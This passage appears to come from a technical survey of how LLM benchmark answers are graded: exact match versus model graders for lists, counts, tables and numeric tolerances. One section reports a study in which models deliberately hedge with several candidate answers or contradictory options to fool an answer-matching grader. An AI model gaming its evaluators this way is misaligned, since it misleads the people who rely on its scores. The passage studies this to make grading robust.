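Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran checked their method in more detail by having people grade 3,313 items from 571 responses by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and a Qwen model, using the same criteria as the judge, GPT-OSS-120B. F1 scores based on the human verdicts had a correlation of 0.965 with those based on the judge's verdicts. On single items, the person and the judge agreed 92.8% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.793.

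Cohen's kappa, like Scott's π, discounts chance agreement, but it estimates that agreement from each grader's own share of "correct" verdicts instead of the average of the two shares. The published figures imply a chance agreement of about 65%, which is high because most of the items were wrong. A grader that rejected everything would have agreed with people on more than three quarters of the items, so kappa is a better guide here than the 92.8% agreement.

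A program with no model grader did nearly as well, with 89.3% agreement and a kappa of 0.735. It accepted every pair with a word overlap of at least 0.5. For short factual items, most of the agreement comes from splitting and pairing, and the model grader adds a modest improvement.

The grading model was slightly stricter than the human graders. GPT-5.4's F1 was 0.349 when people graded its answers and 0.328 when the grading model did, and the other two models also scored lower with the grading model. The graders that Thakur and colleagues tested were mostly lenient and accepted doubtful answers.

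ListQA's grading instructions may contribute to the strictness, because their examples are inconsistent about extra details. One example accepts "Malia Obama" with an added date of birth. Another rejects a response that gives the right football team and years because it adds statistics that the grader can't check against the reference. A grader has to guess which example applies to a new case.

Changing the grader made little difference to the scores. Three Qwen models, the smallest with 4 billion parameters, regraded all of Claude Opus 4.6's responses. The F1 scores they gave each question differed from GPT-OSS-120B's by 0.022 to 0.024 on average. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran also ran GPT-OSS-120B as the grader five times on the responses of three models. The overall scores varied by at most 0.0017, but the scores for 10% to 14% of the questions changed between runs.

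Averages are more reliable than verdicts on individual lists. If the grader agrees with a person on 92.8% of items and its errors are independent, it agrees on every item in a five-item list only 69% of the time. Errors partly cancel out in an average F1, but a single wrong verdict can change a list's set match result.

Gupta and colleagues use a method between the two. Gemini 2.5 Flash receives the complete response and must return true or false for each reference item, then list any extra answers. The example in its prompt marks Belgium and France as found and lists Italy as extra. The method needs only one model call and no program to split the response, so it also works when the answer is spread over several sentences. It also makes the grader check explicitly for missing items. The researchers don't report how often the verdicts agreed with people's, so it isn't known how much this helps.

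None of these studies gave a recent model grader correct lists in shuffled order and counted how many it rejected. This test would take little work. Shuffling a correct unordered list leaves it correct, so nobody would have to grade the shuffled lists by hand. The same method could measure false accepts, using correct lists with one item removed or with one added that clearly doesn't belong.

### Tables and items with several parts

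Some list questions require several facts about each item. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has 200 tasks that each require a whole table. One task is to list every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025, and its reference answer has 533 rows and five columns.

The program gives a score of zero if the table is unreadable or has the wrong columns. Otherwise it matches rows by a key column, here the date, and a model helps align keys that are worded differently. Each column has its own grading rule. For the concerts, the program uses exact match for the date, the concert's name and the country, and a model grader for the city and the venue. Other tasks use special comparisons for numbers, dates or web addresses. An evaluator can thus use exact match where wording is fixed and a model grader only where it varies.

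A key column would also solve the problem of the three distances in ReCoQA. If the response gave each shopping centre's name beside its distance, the program could match the distances by name, in any order. But matching by key ignores order even when the question requires it. The concert task asks for chronological order, but its published grading rules don't include a check for it.

The unit of grading also affects the score. A ListQA question asks for large stadiums and arenas that opened in California between 2017 and 2024, with five details about each. Claude Opus 4.6 listed three of the five venues in the reference answer but left out one of Chase Center's two home teams. ListQA grades a venue and its details as one item, so only two of the three were correct. Precision was 2/3, recall 2/5 and F1 0.5. Counting each name and detail as a separate cell would give 17 correct cells out of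 18 in the response and 30 in the reference answer, for an F1 of 0.708. Grading whole items suits users who need complete records, and grading cells shows how many individual facts were right.

Wong and colleagues report scores for cells, rows and complete tables. Their best result for complete tables came from several copies of OpenAI's o3 working together, which got only 5.1% of tables perfect. The same system had an F1 of 57.3% for cells and 37.8% for rows.

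With tables this large, even an accurate grader can reject a perfect response. The city and venue columns of the concert table contain 1,066 cells. If the model grader wrongly rejected one correct cell in a thousand, and its errors were independent, a perfect table would pass about 34% of the time. The same venues recur, so errors would cluster, and the actual pass rate could be higher or lower.

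To check the automatic grading, people assessed the cells in 200 responses, one for each task. They agreed with the automatic verdicts 97.8% to 98.3% of the time, depending on which of four models was the grader. These figures include cells graded by exact match, so they do not measure the accuracy of the model grader alone. The researchers had also compared automatic and human scores while building the benchmark. Whenever the two were less than 95% similar, they revised the task or its reference answer and checked again. The high agreement is partly a result of these revisions, and the same graders may do worse on tables that have not been corrected this way.

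## Grading counts: when a list is given in place of a number

The reference answer to a "how many" question is a single number, so grading is usually simple. If the reference is 18, an answer of 17 is wrong. Grading is harder when the response is a bare list, which names items but states no number. Exact match rejects every bare list, because no list of names equals "18". A model grader may accept a bare list, as GPT-OSS-120B did with the list of shopping centres in ReCoQA.

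### Six responses to a reference of 18

A grader judging a bare list against a reference count must recognise that the question asks for a number, count the distinct items, and compare the total with the reference. A grader that skips the counting can only check whether the items look plausible.

Evaluators can use a complete-list policy, which accepts a bare list if it contains every correct item and no others, or a number-only policy, which rejects every bare list. The table shows how each policy grades six responses.

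| Response | What a careful check finds | Complete-list policy | Number-only policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 correct names | 18 distinct items | accept | reject |
| 18 entries, with one name repeated | 17 distinct items | reject | reject |
| 18 different names, two of them wrong | 16 correct items, two missing | reject | reject |
| 15 correct names | three items missing | reject | reject |
| Five correct names "and others" | no total | reject | reject |
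| 18 correct names, then "17 in total" | a list and a total that disagree | reject | reject |

The two policies differ only in how they grade the complete list. A grader that accepts a list without counting it makes a mistake under either policy, even if the list turns out to be complete, because it would also have accepted the list of 15.

A grader that counts entries instead of distinct items can make mistakes when a list repeats a name. It would accept the 18 entries with one repeat and reject a list of 19 entries that covers all 18 places and repeats one.

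Counting the names can't catch the two wrong ones, because two correct names are missing and the total is still 18. The reference answer contains no names, so the grader needs a separate reference list to find the error. Checking the names is somewhat unfair, because a model that based its count on the same faulty list but replied only "18" would pass.

The last response gives a number after the names, so it isn't just a list. That number is its answer, and it is wrong. The names don't help, because counting them gives a different total and the reader has to choose between the two.

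### Should a complete list pass?

A complete list might deserve to pass even when the reference answer is a number. In *Five ways to test an LLM's answer and what each one misses*, the test engineer Bezjak gives the example of a small Llama model that was asked how many planets are in the solar system. The reference answer was "8", and the model returned a bulleted list of all eight planets, plus a section about Pluto. Bezjak and a model grader both marked the response correct, while exact match and three measures of text similarity failed it. Bezjak mentions elsewhere that the response contains the character "8", so this isn't a pure case of a list replacing a number. But the judgment seems right even without the "8", because a reader can count the eight planets listed.

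A complete list is also better evidence of knowledge than a number. A model could guess "18" correctly by luck, but it could hardly guess the names of 18 shopping centres. Readers can check a list, too. Ghosh, Razniewski and Weikum (2022) argue in *Answering Count Questions with Structured Answers from Text* that a number alone is often unsatisfactory. Someone told that John Lennon wrote 180 songs for the Beatles may find the figure too high to believe, perhaps because they are thinking only of the popular ones. Their system therefore supports its number with examples of what it counted. This argument supports giving names along with the number, but not leaving the number out.

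The number-only policy rejects a list because the question asked for a total and the response didn't give one. Zhang and colleagues take this view of ReCoQA. Counting may also be the difficult part of the task. If a model can find the items but can't count them, accepting its list gives it credit for a step that the grader or the reader had to do.

A bare list also doesn't commit the model to a total. If someone asks how many languages are spoken in Indonesia and the response names 30, the list could be meant as complete or as a set of examples, whereas the answer "30" would be wrong. And a list will fail if the answer goes to a program that needs an integer, such as one that adds up the shopping centres in several districts.

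The choice of policy should depend on the instructions given to the answering model. If they require a number, the number-only policy is fair and much simpler to apply. If they don't, rejecting a complete list mostly measures whether the model guessed the expected format. The complete-list policy is easy to apply to a list of eight planets, which a reader can count at a glance, but harder with 18 or 180 names, because someone has to count them.

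### How well language models count lists

If a model grader does the counting, the complete-list policy is only as reliable as the grader's count. Recent models count short, tidy lists well. In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) showed models three worked examples, then gave them lists of letters or words and asked how many items each contained. Qwen3.5 was right 78% of the time with 2 billion parameters, 96% with 4 billion and 100% with 9 billion. Larger models also stayed close to 100% on lists of up to 20 items, without writing out any reasoning.

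Older models did much worse, even on shorter lists. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, tested seven open-weight models, most of them from 2024, on lists of 3 to 15 items. On lists of common English words, accuracy ranged from about 30% to 89%. These models were given no worked examples, so age may not explain the whole difference.

The errors also followed patterns. Qwen2.5-32B counted every list of 10 correctly but only 5% of the lists of 11, because it tended to replace odd totals with a nearby even number. A grader that did the same could count 17 names as 18 and accept the list when the correct number is 18. When Llama 3.1-70B miscounted, it nearly always counted too few, which would make a grader reject complete lists.

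The kind of item in a list can affect counting accuracy as much as the number of items. In *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*, Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026) asked four models to count addresses, chemicals, cities, people's names, phone numbers and symbols. The lists had 7 to 650 entries, with no duplicates or irrelevant items. OpenAI's o3 was 41 percentage points more accurate on its best kind of item than on its worst. The gap was 24 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 6 for Kimi K2. An evaluator who tests a grader on cities therefore can't assume that it will count chemicals equally well.

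More than half of each model's wrong answers in that study were multiples of ten. This is a particular risk when the reference count is a round number, because a grader may miscount a list of 97 names as 100 and wrongly mark it as matching a reference of 100.

Items scattered through prose are harder to count. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) hid 1 to 20 short records in longer passages and asked models how many there were. In passages of about 1,000 tokens, models that answered immediately had a median accuracy of 100% with 3 records, 30% with 10 and 0% with 20. A response that describes each of 18 shopping centres in a sentence or two would look more like these passages than like a bulleted list.

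Letting the models reason first raised their accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, averaged over all the counts and passage lengths. Shan and colleagues found that the reasoning models went through the records one at a time. This suggests a rough formula for their accuracy. If a model misses each of N records with probability γ, and the misses are independent, it counts correctly with probability

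(1 − γ)^N.

A grader with a 1% chance of error on each item would count 18 items correctly about 83% of the time, and 100 items about 37% of the time.

Reasoning seems to help a model count only if it can tell the items apart. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models to count identical letters in sequences of growing length. The median model reached 50 letters before it was wrong more often than right, the best reached 627, and Claude Fable 5 reached 317. For 77 models that they could run with and without reasoning, the median change from reasoning was zero. Dai and Fan explain that a note made partway through a row of identical letters can't be tied to a particular letter. Shopping centres have names, so a grader can number them as it goes. But it has to write the numbers down before it answers, and a grader like the one in *Cortex*,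 which returns a single letter, can't do that unless it reasons before replying.

Dai and Fan tested several models, including GPT-OSS-120B, the grader in the ReCoQA comparison. Its limit was 48 repeated letters when commas separated them, 20 with spaces and 122 with vertical bars. A list of 18 is below all three limits, so its length alone would not necessarily have caused the grader to miscount. However, these limits were measured on repeated letters, not names. When the letters to be counted were mixed with others, GPT-OSS-120B and five other open-weight models answered correctly only 10% to 48% of the time, at counts far below their usual limits. A grader has a similar task if it must count only the correct names in a list that also contains wrong ones.

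All of these studies asked for a count without suggesting one. A grader already has the reference answer, 18, when it starts to count, and this may push it towards finding 18 items. None of the studies measured that effect, though testing the grader on lists missing one item would reveal it.

### Responses that name several candidates

A model can also avoid committing to one number by giving several totals, such as "17 or 18, depending on the source". As with a list, the grader then has to find the answer in a longer response. However, at most one of the totals can be right, whereas the items in a complete list are all correct.

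Whether such responses pass depends largely on the grader's instructions. The permissive prompt from Chandak and colleagues lets a response add other possible answers, so "17 or 18" could pass. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used a prompt that told GPT-4o to mark a response correct if any part of it agrees with the reference answer, and incorrect if it directly contradicts the reference. "17 or 18" arguably does both. Two of the researchers graded 235 responses by the same criteria and agreed with GPT-4o on 90.2% and 86.0% of them. Overall agreement was good, but these figures don't show how GPT-4o graded the few responses, if any, that named several candidates.

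Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, tested whether a model can raise its score by writing such responses on purpose. They took questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, removed the answer options, and dropped questions that made no sense without them. This left 3,367 questions from MMLU-Pro and 198 from GPQA-Diamond. GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B answered each question in four ways:

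- **Baseline:** a concise answer of three or four sentences.
- **Verbose:** an answer of 10 to 15 sentences.
- **Strategic:** a vague answer that includes several candidates if the model is unsure.
- **Forward:** an answer with the correct option near the start and a contradictory one near the end, both presented as valid. For this version the model received the options.

The example in the strategic prompt answers a question about the capital of Spain with both Madrid and Barcelona. GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-2B each compared every response with the reference answer. Each model graded every response twice, once with a yes-or-no verdict and once with a score from 0 to 1, which allows partial credit.

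Under yes-or-no scoring, the tactics lowered the average score across the two answering models in every comparison except those graded by Gemma-2-2B on GPQA-Diamond. Gemma was a poor grader generally, and it accepted every response in some sets.

Khatore and colleagues also report an attack success rate, which under yes-or-no scoring is the share of questions on which the manipulated response passed and the baseline response failed. For the strategic responses on GPQA-Diamond, this rate ranged from 0 to 9.4%, depending on the grader, the answering model and the type of question. Under partial-credit scoring, it ranged from 13.0% to 48.9%.

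The two ranges measure different things. With partial credit, any increase counts as a success, even from 0.2 to 0.3, and the rate doesn't account for responses whose scores fell. When GPT-4.1 mini graded its own strategic answers to non-mathematical questions, 34.9% scored higher than the baseline, yet the average score fell slightly. Under partial credit, Qwen2.5-7B's strategic answers did average higher than its baseline answers in seven of eight comparisons, but by at most 0.22 standard deviations. Yes-or-no scoring is therefore safer against this tactic, but by less than the success rates suggest.

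These results don't settle how graders treat bare lists. The strategic responses were meant to be vague, and the models were told that they didn't need to be accurate, so the responses may have scored lower because they no longer contained the correct answer. In one printed example, the baseline answer gives the wavelengths of an ionised lithium atom as one-ninth of hydrogen's. The strategic version mentions only a factor related to the square of the atomic number, without giving the figure. That example doesn't test whether a grader would reject a list of several candidates that includes the correct answer.

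A complete bare list is correct and doesn't contradict the reference, but it leaves out the total. A grader that is strict about contradictions could still accept the list because every name fits the question. The study didn't test this, since it didn't separate out "how many" questions or include a list condition.

### Letting a program read the number

The simplest solution is to ask for the number in its own field, such as "count", with an optional second field for the names. Searching the whole response for a number is much less reliable. Ait Hou and colleagues take the first integer in a response, while Dai and Fan take the last. For "17 or 18", the first rule gives 17 and the second gives 18.

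Bare lists can also contain numbers that aren't meant as counts. The ReCoQA list included a place called 2013 Times Square, from which the first-integer rule could extract a count of 2013. Numbering the items can also produce a count. *DecoyCount* (2026), a benchmark on visual counting, uses the last line that contains an integer and marks a response without one as wrong. If a bare list ended with "18. Tianhong Shopping Mall", this rule would extract 18, even if the list contained duplicates or wrong names. The evaluator would then unintentionally accept some bare lists, depending only on whether the model used numbers or bullets.

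With a separate field, the program can follow a fixed procedure:

1. Read the count field and convert it to an integer. Ghosh and colleagues first try ordinary number conversion, which handles "17" and "17.0", and then look up number words such as "seventeen".
2. If the field contains one whole number, accept the response only if it equals the reference count. Ignore the names, even if their total is different.
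3. If the field contains several numbers or a range, reject the response.
4. If the field is empty, apply the policy chosen before the test. Under the number-only policy, reject the response. Under the complete-list policy, apply set match against a reference list.

Without a reference list, the program can only compare the number of distinct items with the reference count, so it will accept a list that includes wrong items in place of missing ones if the total is right. It should also reject any list that ends in "and others" or "etc.", since such a list has no definite length. The two counts should be exactly equal, because a 1% tolerance, which may suit a price, would accept 201 for 200.

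The answering model needs enough output tokens to count before it fills in the field. In one of Dai and Fan's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out its counting in prose despite an instruction to return only an integer. A cap of 128 tokens cut off 400 of its 460 replies, and its measured limit was no more than 65 letters. With a cap of 8,192 tokens, the limit was at least 320 letters.

The evaluator's own code should count the items in a list, so that the count doesn't depend on the model using a tool correctly. Ríos-García and colleagues gave models a Python tool and had them submit a list together with its length, which a program checked against the actual number of items. Accuracy rose, but the models still made errors, and the accuracy gap between kinds of item grew.

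Evaluators can also report how many responses were bare lists and how many of those were complete. Readers who prefer the other policy can then work out the score under it.

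## Grading exact numbers: tolerance, rounding and units

A count needs only an exact comparison. Prices and distances are measured or calculated and then rounded, so a response can differ from the reference answer in its last digits and still be correct. For these, the evaluator has to choose a tolerance, which is the largest difference from the reference at which a response is still graded as correct. A tolerance that suits prices can be too loose for counts, so that a wrong count is graded as correct.

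### Which numbers have to match exactly

In ReCoQA, a response of 19 shopping centres is wrong if the reference count is 18, a difference of 5.6%. A response of 94,664 yuan differs from the reference price of 94,664.25 by 0.0003%. Most people would accept it unless the question asked for two decimal places, as the prompt for HIRE-Agent did.

These two cases suggest that a small enough percentage would separate right answers from wrong ones, but it doesn't. If the reference is the year 1995, a response of 1994 is only 0.05% off and is still wrong. If the reference is 9.4 yards, a response of 9.361 yards is 0.4% off and is right, because it rounds to 9.4. Any percentage that accepts the length also accepts the year. The program therefore needs to know what kind of number it is comparing:

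- **Counts and years** must be equal to the reference.
- **Identifiers**, such as postcodes and phone numbers, must also match exactly, but as text. Hangzhou's dialling code is 0571, and a program that converts it to a number loses the zero.
- **Measurements and calculated amounts** need a tolerance, which depends on how precisely anyone can know the answer.
- **Rough estimates**, such as the number of books that fit in a library, need a much wider range.

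You can't always tell from a question's wording what kind of number the answer is. A city's population is a count, but nobody knows it exactly, and the reference answer is usually rounded.

### From text to a number

Before it can compare anything, the program has to turn the response into a number. It can do so in five steps:

1. **Extract the answer.** As with counts, a separate field or a fixed marker is far more reliable than a search through the whole response.
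2. **Remove separators.** "94,664.25" in English is "94.664,25" in German. A response of "1,234" could mean either 1234 or 1.234, so the prompt should specify a format.
3. **Convert words and scale.** The program should be able to read "eighteen", "120k", "1.2 million" and "5.76 × 10³". In Chinese, prices often appear in units of ten thousand (万), so 9.47万 yuan is 94,700 yuan.
4. **Convert units.** One yard is exactly 0.9144 metres, so 100 metres is 109.361 yards. If the response gives no unit, the program can assume the one that the question asked for. If it gives a unit of the wrong kind, such as kilograms for a length, the program should reject it.
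5. **Compare** the result with the reference, either exactly or within the tolerance.

The program must treat the reference answer the same way as the response. If it turns "45%" into 0.45 but leaves a reference of "45" unchanged, it will reject a correct answer. It should also convert units before it rounds. Rounding 109.361 yards to 109 before subtracting 100 gives a difference of 9 yards, not 9.4.

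An exact comparison can wrongly fail on decimals because most programming languages store them in binary. For example, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004, which isn't equal to 0.3. Decimal arithmetic avoids this.

### Absolute, relative and rounding tolerances

Let x be the number in the response and r the reference number. With an absolute tolerance a, the program accepts the response if

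|x − r| ≤ a.

With a relative tolerance ρ, it accepts the response if

|x − r| ≤ ρ|r|.

An absolute tolerance suits answers of similar size, such as distances within a city, while a relative tolerance suits answers that range from a few yuan to several million. When the reference is zero, a relative tolerance accepts only an exact zero, so many programs accept a response that passes either test.

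A rounding rule takes the tolerance from the reference answer itself. If the reference has d decimal places, the program accepts any response that rounds to it, which means roughly

|x − r| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ.

For 9.4 yards, d is 1, so the program accepts answers from 9.35 to 9.45. The table shows the results of applying an exact comparison, a 1% relative tolerance and the rounding rule to the four examples.

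| Reference | Response | Difference | Exact | Within 1% | Rounds to the reference | Sensible verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 shopping centres | 19 | 5.6% | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| The year 1995 | 1994 | 0.05% | reject | accept | reject | reject |
| 94,664.25 yuan | 94,664 | 0.0003% | reject | accept | reject | accept, unless the question asks for decimals |
| 9.4 yards | 9.361 | 0.4% | reject | accept | accept | accept |

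No column gives the sensible verdict in every row. The rounding rule comes close, but it rejects the price because the response is less precise than the reference. A program could round both numbers to the precision of the less precise one, but it would also need a minimum precision, or it would accept "9 yards" for 9.4 and "90,000 yuan" for 94,664.25.

### Number rules in graders' prompts

A model grader can do all these steps at once, but its prompt has to specify how much difference to allow. Current prompts vary widely on this.

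*CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.5 as a grader with the template from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of 830 questions that AI agents answer by searching a fixed collection of web documents. Under this template, the grader must extract the final answer, explain its reasoning and reply "yes" if the answer matches the reference or "is within a small margin of error for numerical problems". The template doesn't specify the size of the margin or define a numerical problem. The grader therefore has to choose a sensible tolerance for measurements, and has a reason to accept wrong counts. For example, 1,019 is within a small margin of 1,018 by almost any standard, though whether 19 is within a small margin of 18 is debatable. The grader must also answer "no" if there is any inconsistency, so both strict and lenient grading could be consistent with the template.

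SimpleQA's template uses a version of the rounding rule in which a number has to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer. If the reference is 120k citations, 115k and 124k pass but 113k fails. The question writer sets the tolerance by choosing how many figures to record. For a reference of 18 or 1995, no other whole number passes, so most counts and years have to match exactly. The rule is less reliable for counts that end in zeros. A reference of 200 could have one, two or three significant figures, and a grader that uses one would accept anything from 150 to 249. Adding the word "exactly" to the reference answer would prevent this.

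The 1% rule of Chandak and colleagues is the most definite of the three, and two graders that do the arithmetic correctly will give the same grade. But as the table shows, it accepts 1994 when the correct answer is 1995.

Other prompts specify no tolerance. Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *KCSAT-ML*, asked a grader only whether the predicted answer "matches" the correct one. The right tolerance isn't always obvious either, even for a short reference answer. In *AgentGym2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, every reference answer is a short string or a number, and a Qwen3 model judges whether the response means the same. One example task asks the agent to find China's annual GDP figures, fit a statistical model called ARIMA, forecast GDP for 2023 and calculate the forecast error. The result depends on the ARIMA settings and on which revision of the GDP figures the agent finds. Two careful analysts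 could get answers that differ by much more than rounding, and a grader given only the two numbers has no way to distinguish a legitimate choice from a mistake.

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by recording the kind of number, the unit and the tolerance with each question, as ListQA's writers recorded whether order matters. The prompt can then include a line such as "This is a count; accept only 18". To check that a grader follows this instruction, the evaluator can take each question whose answer is a count, add one to the reference and submit the result as a response. Any of these responses that the grader accepts is a false accept.

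### Whole-number answers to exam questions

Park and colleagues provide the largest comparison of a program and a model grader on exact numbers. Their benchmark contains mathematics questions from South Korea's university entrance exam. Of the 339 questions they gave to models, 227 have whole-number answers, which a program can check without any tolerance. The model grader was an August 2025 version of GPT-5. Its prompt contained the response and the reference answer but not the question.

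The models produced 95,072 responses to these 227 questions. The program could extract an answer from 70,431 (74.1%) of them, and its verdicts on those agreed with GPT-5's 99.31% of the time. Of the 483 disagreements, 351 were responses that GPT-5 accepted and the program rejected, and the other 132 were the reverse.

The counts don't support Park and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-5 shows "no systematic tendency to accept or to reject". Of the 483 disagreements, 351 were lenient. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, about 242 would be lenient, and 351 is ten standard deviations above that.

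That calculation treats the disagreements as independent, which they aren't. Each question averages about 419 responses, because the researchers ran many models and settings on the same questions and repeated many of the runs. A single question that confuses the program or the grader could therefore produce dozens of disagreements in the same direction. This makes the imbalance less certain, but it could account for the imbalance only if the 483 disagreements carried no more information than about 19 independent ones. A few troublesome questions could have that effect, and the researchers don't break the disagreements down by question. Resampling whole questions instead of single responses would give a fair margin of error.

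The raw counts may understate the imbalance, because GPT-5 can be more lenient than the program only on responses the program rejects, and stricter only on those it accepts. The paper's average accuracies suggest that about 55% of the responses were correct. If that also holds for these 70,431, GPT-5 accepted about 1.1% of the responses the program rejected, and rejected about 0.3% of those it accepted.

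The program may have been wrong, so the imbalance doesn't prove that GPT-5 was too lenient. The program had four ways of finding the answer, and the disagreements depended heavily on which one it used. The last column is calculated from the published percentages.

| Where the program found the number | Responses | Agreement | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| The response was only the answer | 10,483 | 99.98% | 2 |
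| In a box that marks the final answer | 34,499 | 99.95% | 18 |
| After a phrase that introduces an answer | 13,343 | 98.89% | 148 |
| On the last line | 12,106 | 97.40% | 315 |

When the answer was unambiguous, the program and GPT-5 disagreed on only 20 of 44,982 responses. The other 463 disagreements occurred where the program had to guess which number was the answer. According to Park and colleagues, the program typically took an intermediate result from a long derivation, while GPT-5 used the stated final answer.

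This would also explain why most disagreements were lenient. If a response ends with the correct answer but the program extracts some other number, the program will nearly always reject it, because an intermediate result seldom happens to equal the reference. GPT-5 then looks lenient when it is right. The explanation is convincing, but the researchers don't report how many of the 483 cases they checked by hand, so the share that GPT-5 got right is unknown. They also don't say whether the 20 unambiguous disagreements were lenient or strict. Even if GPT-5 was wrong in all 20, its error rate on clearly marked whole numbers was only 0.04%.

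The pattern also explains why agreement was lower when the answering models had reasoning switched on (99.05%) than when they had it off (99.58%). Models that reason write longer responses, so the program had to guess on 46% of their responses, compared with 26% without reasoning. On unambiguous answers, agreement was about 99.95% in both groups.

The 99.31% figure excludes the 24,641 responses from which the program extracted nothing. Many evaluators would count these as wrong, as Inspect does when it can't find the expected pattern. Every correct answer among them would then be a false reject, and the two graders' scores could differ by far more than the published disagreements suggest. For whole numbers, the main difficulty was finding the answer. The program and GPT-5 hardly ever disagreed once a response marked its answer clearly.

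### Errors over units

The exam answers were plain whole numbers. Graders have done much worse, at least in the past, when an answer comes with a unit. Goldie, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2025) checked 100 verdicts by hand from each of three graders on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, in *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use*. All three graders were models from 2024.

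| Grader | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27b | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 10% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4% | 0% |

Every error involved units. The same Gemma model had made fewer errors on general-knowledge questions, with 4% false accepts and 1% false rejects, so the researchers checked the arithmetic answers separately. They chose Gemini 1.5 Pro to grade them, even though it cost more.

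The graders also erred in opposite directions. If the percentages are shares of all 100 verdicts, as they probably are, and the graders had all marked the same responses, Gemma would have scored them 15 points too high and GPT-4o 10 points too low. Goldie and colleagues found that the graders still agreed on which answering models were better, so with errors of this size a comparison of models would still have been reliable, but the accuracy figures would not.

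The paper doesn't include the disputed answers, but the prompt for grading arithmetic may explain the disputes. It lists "10", "10.00", "$10" and "$10.00" as equivalent, which makes the dollar sign optional but doesn't cover responses in a different unit. If the reference is 10 and the question asks for dollars, "10 cents" is wrong and "1,000 cents" is right. A lenient grader could take the examples to mean that units never matter, while a strict one could apply them only to dollar signs and reject "10 dollars".

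Much of this uncertainty would go away if the question named the unit, so that the response needed only a number, and the reference answer included the unit, so that the grader didn't have to infer it. A program that converts units, as in the fourth step above, would then grade "1,000 cents" correctly. The check is small and the graders are old, so current models may not make these errors at the same rate. But reading a hundred verdicts on answers with units takes perhaps an hour, and here it exposed a fault that the check on general-knowledge questions had missed.

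### Rounding and rough estimates in physics

Physics answers combine units with rounding, and some have no single correct value. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) used 1,151 questions from English school exams and university textbooks, with answers written by GPT-3.5. Three people marked each answer, and the researchers normally took the majority mark as correct. Five models from late 2025 (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1) then marked the same answers, once without the official solution and once with it. They returned marks without written reasoning.

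The researchers looked closely at the answers on which all five models gave the same verdict and the people gave the opposite one.

| Unanimous error | Without the solution | With the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Full marks from the models, none from people | 13 | 2 |
| No marks from the models, full marks from people | 9 | 12 |

The solution removed most of the false accepts. Without it, all five models accepted a force of 4,198,320 newtons on the bottom of a swimming pool, when the correct value is 28 million. They also accepted 2.76 kilograms of evaporated water, which is 6.6% more than the correct 2.59. Both answers had suitable units and a plausible size, and the models apparently didn't redo the calculation.

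The solution did not reduce false rejects. The increase from 9 to 12 is too small to mean much by itself, but the solution didn't help on a larger set of answers either. On the 652 answers that people gave full marks, the five models' average mark fell short by 7.9% of the available marks without the solution and by 8.4% with it. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that a solution gives the grader a number to match but doesn't specify how close a response has to be. The prompts may also have contributed, because the version with the solution included an instruction to be strict about what earns credit.

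The 9.4 yards above comes from one of the false rejects. The question asks which is longer, a 100-metre football pitch or a 100-yard American football field, and by how much. GPT-3.5 answered 9.361 yards, which human graders gave full marks and all five models gave none. The researchers discuss this case among the verdicts that the models reached without the solution, so the models had to work out the difference themselves rather than compare 9.361 with 9.4, the less precise value. The researchers cite the case as an example of graders being too rigid about rounding, but it is poor evidence of how the models treat rounding when they have a reference. It does show that five models can agree on a wrong verdict about a simple conversion.

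Rough estimates were another source of false rejects. One question asks how many books fit in a library with 3,500 square metres of floor space, and the official solution is 6 × 10⁵. People accepted GPT-3.5's estimate as reasonable, while the models rejected it. A tolerance of 1% makes no sense here, since anyone who assumes slightly thicker books or wider corridors will get a different answer. An evaluator can instead compare orders of magnitude and accept a response if

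|log₁₀(x/r)| ≤ 0.5.

This allows the response to be about three times too large or too small. For the library, it accepts anything from about 190,000 to 1.9 million books. The evaluator has to record which questions to grade this way, because the rule would also accept 50 shopping centres when the reference answer is 18.

A wide tolerance can also accept a wrong method that happens to give a number close to the reference. In one question about a cork pushed into a full wine jug, the correct answer is 5.76 × 10³ newtons and GPT-3.5 answered about 5,882. All five grading models were given the solution and awarded full marks, but the human graders awarded none because the derivation was wrong. GPT-3.5's answer is 2.1% too high, so a program with a 5% tolerance would have accepted it, while a 1% tolerance or the rounding rule would have rejected it. The models may have accepted the answer because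 it was close or because the derivation looked sound, but the marks alone don't show which.

The researchers also gave the five models false solutions, which DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the five, had made by altering the correct ones. Some answers were ten times too large or too small, some had the wrong sign, and some had the main number doubled. The average marking error, as a share of the available marks, rose from 8.3% with the correct solutions to 31.6% with the false ones. On five questions worth several marks each, all five models gave zero to an answer that people had marked as fully correct. A program would also reject a correct number if the reference had a misplaced decimal point. The models could check the physics but still often graded by the false number, so the reference answers and their units need checking even when a model does the grading.

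## Measuring how often the two graders disagree

Two graders can give a benchmark almost the same score while disagreeing on many of the responses. An evaluator can measure how often this happens, and which grader is right when it does, with an audit:

1. Save one set of responses and run both graders on it. If the models answer the questions again for the second grader, a different verdict may only reflect a different answer.
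2. Record both verdicts for every response, along with the type of answer: unordered list, ordered list, count, measured number or name. If the exact-match program can't find an answer, count that as a rejection, because it lowers the score like any other.
3. Count the responses that both graders accept, that both reject, and that only one accepts. Do this for the whole set and again for each type of answer.
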